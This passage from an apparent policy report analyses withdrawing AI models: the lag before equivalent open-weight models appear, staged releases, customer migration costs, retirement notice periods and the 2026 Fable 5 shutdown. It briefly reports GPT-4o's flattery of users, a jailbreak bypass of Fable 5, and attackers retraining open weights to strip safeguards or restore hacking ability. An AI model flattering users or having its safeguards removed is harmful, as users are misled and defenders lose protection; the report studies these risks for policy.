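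According to Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5 when Moonshot published the Kimi weights on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release. Even if the government had kept Fable 5 offline permanently, people who download models would have had access to that general level of ability within about five months of its release.

The time left shrinks with every day that officials wait. If g is the gap in days, t the age of the hosted model when it goes offline, D the daily harm avoided and C the daily cost to users and the developer, the net benefit is roughly

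(g − t)(D − C)

Suppose an equivalent open model will appear after a gap of 93 days, and withdrawing the hosted model avoids $50 million of harm a day but costs $30 million a day. Withdrawal on day 3 would have a net benefit of $1.8 billion, compared with $660 million on day 60. Once the open model is out, the harm avoided falls towards zero while the cost continues, so the developer should normally restore the hosted model. A government that takes this argument seriously should review any withdrawal order whenever a strong open model appears.

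At the autumn 2026 rate of about 26 patches a week for flaws reported through Project Glasswing, maintainers would produce about 345 more patches in three months (93 days), against a backlog of over 4,400. That would help, particularly if they fixed the worst flaws first, but most of the backlog would remain.

Raschka's index measures general ability, and the gap in a specific dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. According to Maier, Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. That may lengthen the gap in hacking, though perhaps not for long. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that this kind of late training usually leaves a model's underlying abilities in place, and that a little more training can restore them.

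### Acting before the weights are out

Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights, so a developer has to find serious defects beforehand. It can start by releasing the model in stages. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For those twelve days, Moonshot could have patched or withdrawn the hosted model.

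Twelve days would have been long enough to notice the flattery in GPT-4o, which users complained about immediately, or the Fable 5 bypass, which Amazon reported after two days, but not the Claude fault that took a month to find. A staged release also protects people only if the developer is willing to stop between stages, and Moonshot made it awkward to postpone the weights by announcing their release date in advance.

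A developer also can't learn everything it needs to know about an open-weight release from hosted use, because people who download a model can remove safeguards that API users generally can't. The developer therefore needs to retrain a copy as an attacker would and test the result before publishing the weights.

If that test goes badly, filters and refusals won't solve the problem, because attackers can remove them. *Deep Ignorance* proposes leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In its experiments, models trained without text related to biological threats resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so this method protects less well against an attacker who already has the right documents. Reuel and colleagues list how to build models that resist harmful modification among the field's open problems.

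*Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests basing how openly a model is released on how safe its developer has shown it to be. MAIAM goes further and would rule out open release for the most capable models. Both approaches would limit the benefits of open weights, which let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages and inspect it without the developer's permission. A US law along these lines also wouldn't bind Moonshot, which makes the leading open model.

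Duties on hosts and repositories would apply wherever the model came from. They could require a cloud host to keep a record of which models and serving software it runs, take a model offline within hours of a valid order, and tell affected customers why. These requirements seem modest, since Cloudflare took GLM-5.3 offline the day after Evron's report. But Cloudflare's status notice was vague, so the duty to inform customers would probably need to be explicit.

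Repositories could also be required to show a defect notice on a model's page and on the pages of its known variants. The notice would warn programmers who are about to build the model into their software, though it wouldn't stop an attacker. Unlike a takedown, it would leave the model available to researchers who want to study the defect.

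## What happens to customers when a hosted model is withdrawn

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, but companies with products built on it may need months to replace it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how open-source projects on GitHub moved off models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the model had shut down. Of these, 9% came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

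Fewer than 82% of the products broke. Two researchers read a sample of the late changes and classed 40% as repairs to a working product and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage. Many GitHub projects also have no customers, although popular projects were as late as obscure ones.

### How a product comes to depend on one model

Tursio sells software that lets employees search company databases by typing a question. It built the product on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k in 2023, adjusted its prompts until the product passed its tests, and wrote code that required the model's answers to be in an exact format. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same prompts passed only 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models sometimes invented database columns or misinterpreted a column called TIMES_LATE as being about time. GPT-4.5-preview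 also added remarks that Tursio's code couldn't read.

At 5,000 searches a day, a 2% failure rate would mean 100 bad results daily. Tursio had already moved to GPT-4.5-preview when OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would withdraw the model, so Tursio had to migrate a second time. It rewrote its prompts for GPT-4.1 and passed every test again.

Verint, which makes software for call centres, had an easier time replacing Claude 3 Haiku in a product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the company chose a successor:

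1. It kept only models that met its rules on privacy, bias, cost and regional availability.
2. It dropped models that couldn't reliably produce the required format, including two from OpenAI.
3. It compared the rest with the old model on correctness and on how often they declined to answer, using human graders to check the automatic scoring.
4. It dropped models that were slower or no more accurate, then checked the style of the answers.
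5. It chose a combination that covered every region and could process files.

The company ended up with two models that together were cheaper than the old one and at least as good. Its original prompt also worked about as well on a new model as versions rewritten for that model. *Prompt Migration* and this study each cover one company, so they mainly show that the difficulty of switching varies. In a wider test, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) used prompts optimised for one model on other models, and they lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4%. A customer that switches may therefore lose the benefit of its tuning but do little worse than with an untuned prompt.

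An upgrade that raises a model's average score can still make it worse at some tasks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
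|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +3.8 points | 10.8% | 4.8% |

The drop in instruction-following almost disappeared when the scoring ignored small formatting errors. A person reading the answers might not notice these errors, but the errors could break a product whose code requires an exact format. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so a business using a model for an easy task should see fewer changes.

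Products that search stored documents often use an *embedding model*, which turns each document into a list of numbers so that software can find similar ones. If that model is withdrawn, the customer eventually has to process every document again, because numbers from a new model don't match those from the old one. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) tested shortcuts that let a new model search the old numbers. In 14 of 15 upgrades, none of them worked as well as keeping the old model, which customers can't do after a withdrawal.

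Kim's data show how much the work varies between types of application:

| Type of application | Share of projects | Files changed (median) | Lines of code added (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Search over stored documents | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Model that the customer trained further | 2% | 14 | 693 |

These figures leave out testing, which can take far longer than changing six lines. Many developers may have skipped it, since only 4.5% of the changes mentioned any evaluation. Some didn't notice that their model had been withdrawn, because their code hid the error, as in an animal-breed identifier that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

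### Who lost what in June 2026

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on government orders three days after their release. Forrester's *Total Recall* concludes that most businesses hadn't yet built anything important on them and that substantial harm was unlikely. Customers could also switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed online.

Legion, the company that sued the government, makes the most specific claim of commercial harm. It was building Fable 5 into products that draft and manage legal cases, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. In its complaint, Legion calls the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argues that it could never regain the competitive ground it was losing, The Next Web reports. The loss of access is well documented, but the size of the damage is Legion's own claim. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without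 Anthropic’s Fable* notes that the model had been available only briefly. Legion's competitors had also lost access, because Anthropic cut off everyone.

Reports of wider disruption have even less evidence behind them. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs the software company APIContext, described a conversation with a manager at a large cloud provider. They had discussed organisations whose automated processes used the newest Claude model by default and stopped working when it was withdrawn. This is plausible, given how often Kim found hidden failures, but the account is second-hand and doesn't identify any of the organisations.

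Security teams objected most loudly. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter against the order. SC Media counted 126 signatures, including those of at least 26 current or former heads of security. The total had reached nearly 150 when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Nusca, *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House*, 2026). They asked for rules based on evidence and public consultation, restrictions no wider than necessary, and "appropriate time given to remediate" (Defense One, 2026).

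The letter also repeated Anthropic's argument that other models could reproduce the finding behind the order, which weakens the claim that defenders suffered. If GPT-5.5 was nearly as good, defenders could have used it during the 18-day shutdown. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security startup, made a similar point, calling the letter contradictory and noting that most defenders had no access to Mythos. As far as is publicly known, nobody has traced a breach to the shutdown.

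Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos still had the older Mythos Preview to fall back on, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had just secured a place in Project Glasswing. The EU lost its promised access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and then had to negotiate with the White House (The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026)). ENISA eventually got the model, but Techzine reports that the terms of access took months to settle, so the order caused only part of the delay.

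The shutdown may have damaged allies' trust more than their security. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had required US agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system their personnel depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that the government then made Anthropic disable a system that US allies depended on. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) compares this to satellite navigation, where the possibility of losing the American GPS signal led Europe to pay for its own system.

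### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a few months after the sycophancy rollback, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Within three days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Altman called the sudden removal of models that people used in their work "a mistake".

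Some users lost a work tool, and others lost something closer to a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 protest posts and found emotional attachment in 402 (27%). Some users had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and building their work around them, and 93 posts expressed both kinds of dependence. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) "cried all morning". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that roughly 30% of about 57,400 posts concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI.

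Researchers found these posts by searching for protest, so the posts don't show how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. Users may also have been wrong about what had changed. Many called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, disputes this.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement in early 2026, effective that February. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* describes this as the end of API access, but at least one dated version was still available through the API in June, when *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) tested it.

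OpenAI presented the August change as an upgrade, but it also removed a model known to flatter users. For some users, that flattery was probably part of the warmth they missed. Bringing GPT-4o back respected their choice, but it also kept a model with this defect available for another six months. Users' attachment to a model is therefore a good reason to withdraw it gradually, even though it does little to show that the model was safe for them.

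### How much notice developers give

Developers promise very different amounts of notice before a planned retirement. Except for xAI, the table uses the policies and dates that Kim collected.

| Developer | Stated minimum | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for most models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | 184 days for a group that includes GPT-4 |
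| Anthropic | 60 days | 62 days for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 |
| Google | An "earliest" date for main models, two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash, postponed from 31 March to 1 June 2026 |
| xAI | None on its retirement page | Nine to ten days for eight models in May 2026 |

xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* confirms the date and the eight models but doesn't say when the company told customers. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, places the email on the night of 5 May, which implies nine to ten days' notice. He quotes a customer who had just paid to move to one of the models: "I will never depend on one of your products again."

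The email said that requests to the old models would stop working. xAI's page said instead that those requests would be redirected to Grok 4.3 and charged at its prices. Redirection avoids an outage, but a customer who missed the email could get different answers and a different bill without seeing any error.

Longer notice does seem to help. Kim finds that, approximately,

odds of a late migration ∝ (days of notice)^(−1.36)

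so doubling the notice cuts the odds by about 61%. If 89% of projects migrate late with 60 days' notice, the formula predicts 76% with 120 days and 55% with 240. The evidence comes from only 13 retirements, however, and one of them has a lot of influence. OpenAI gave a year's notice before ending its Assistants API, and only about 14% of projects were late. But leaving that service meant rewriting code, so its users had more reason to plan ahead. With 183 days' notice for another OpenAI model, 97% were late.

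Companies that resell a model can lengthen or shorten the notice customers get. Oracle kept Grok 4 Fast until 15 August, three months after xAI retired it, according to Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 Fast (Deprecated)*. Databricks extends short notices to 30 days by redirecting requests to a replacement, provided it is compatible and costs the same. UT Dallas removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own AI service a month before Anthropic shut the model down, according to the university's *CometAI Deprecated Model List*.

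### Dependence can delay a recall or make it easier

Customers who depend on a model give its developer a reason to delay withdrawing it, but that reason is weaker if they can switch to an older model. In the earlier invented example, the flagship's developer gained $20 million from each day of waiting and risked $10 million. If an older model would keep 60% of that revenue, waiting would gain only $8 million, so the developer would withdraw the flagship.

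Developers may also overestimate how many customers they would lose. O'Brien and colleagues worried that customers could switch to a rival the same day. In Kim's data, only 8% of projects that named their new model had switched provider, and those whose product had broken were no more likely to leave. Another 16% added a second provider. But the developers in these cases usually had a newer model to offer, and they might lose many more customers after an emergency withdrawal with no good substitute.

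### Preparing customers for a recall

A recall for an urgent danger can't come with six months' notice, so customers need to prepare before one happens. Forrester recommends listing every process that relies on a particular model, testing fallbacks in advance, and using software that can send requests to more than one provider. In Kim's study, projects that already had such software made smaller changes than others of similar complexity but were about as likely to be late (70%). Even with the software, someone still has to choose and test a second model, as Verint did.

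A fallback model also has to be free of the defect that led to the withdrawal. If a jailbreak works on several models from one company, a competitor's model may be the safer choice.

*Pinned versions* let a customer keep using a dated version of a model while testing the next one. If the version isn't pinned, the developer can change the model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers write down what a model must do, such as produce valid code, test each update against those requirements, and block any that fails.

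Pinning a dated version may not guarantee identical behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework* reports opposite results from the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update, but a change in the software that ran the model could also explain it, and this is only one case. More seriously, a customer who pins a defective version keeps the defect, so a developer must be able to override the pin in a recall.

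Notice rules should distinguish recalls from retirements. Six months' notice seems a reasonable minimum before a widely used model is retired. In a recall, the developer should tell customers at once what is wrong and which replacement it has tested. Kim suggests putting retirement warnings in the API's responses, because emails often go to the wrong person. The same channel would work for recalls. Customers should be able to choose in advance whether their requests go to a substitute or stop. A writing assistant can probably switch automatically, but software that checks medicine doses should stop until someone has tested the new model.

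Exemptions for critical users make sense when the danger comes from other people's misuse. A hospital that uses a model to find flaws in its own network could keep it while the developer cuts off anonymous accounts. But if the model gives wrong doses, the hospital is the customer that most needs to stop using it. Exemptions can also be political. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 in June were all American, and the University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guaranteed access with each other, because commercial contracts didn't protect allies.

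The same paper recommends running frontier models locally, beyond the reach of a foreign "kill switch". This would protect a country from a mistaken or hostile order but make a justified recall much harder. A government that runs models locally needs its own way to receive defect notices and install corrected versions.

Contracts could require the developer to keep a tested fallback model with enough capacity for everyone who would move to it, and to help customers transfer any fine-tuning they have done. They should also exclude safety recalls from uptime guarantees, because penalties for downtime would give the developer a financial reason to leave a dangerous model online.

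### Who should pay

Suppose a withdrawal forces customers to spend $30 million on emergency work. If the developer has to reimburse them only when it withdraws the model, it has an extra $30 million incentive to keep quiet about the defect. If it never has to reimburse them, it has too little incentive to prevent defects or maintain a fallback.

A better rule would charge the developer for each day that the defective model stays in service after the first credible warning. At $3 million a day, the developer would pay more the longer it waited, until it withdrew the model. The charge would still do little to deter a developer that expects nobody to discover the defect.

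Business customers should also bear some of the cost. A business knows better than its supplier which of its processes can't stop, and if the developer paid for everything, the business would have little reason to test a fallback. But someone who talks to a chatbot every evening can't run a migration test, so the developer should pay for a gradual transition unless the danger is too urgent to allow one.

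If a government orders a withdrawal and a court later finds that it had no adequate basis, the government should compensate customers for losses they can prove. Officials would then have a reason to check the evidence and keep the order narrow. But they might also hesitate when a danger is real but hard to prove, so compensation should depend on what they knew at the time, not on whether the danger turned out to be real. For the June order, compensation would probably have been small, because few customers had come to depend on the models.
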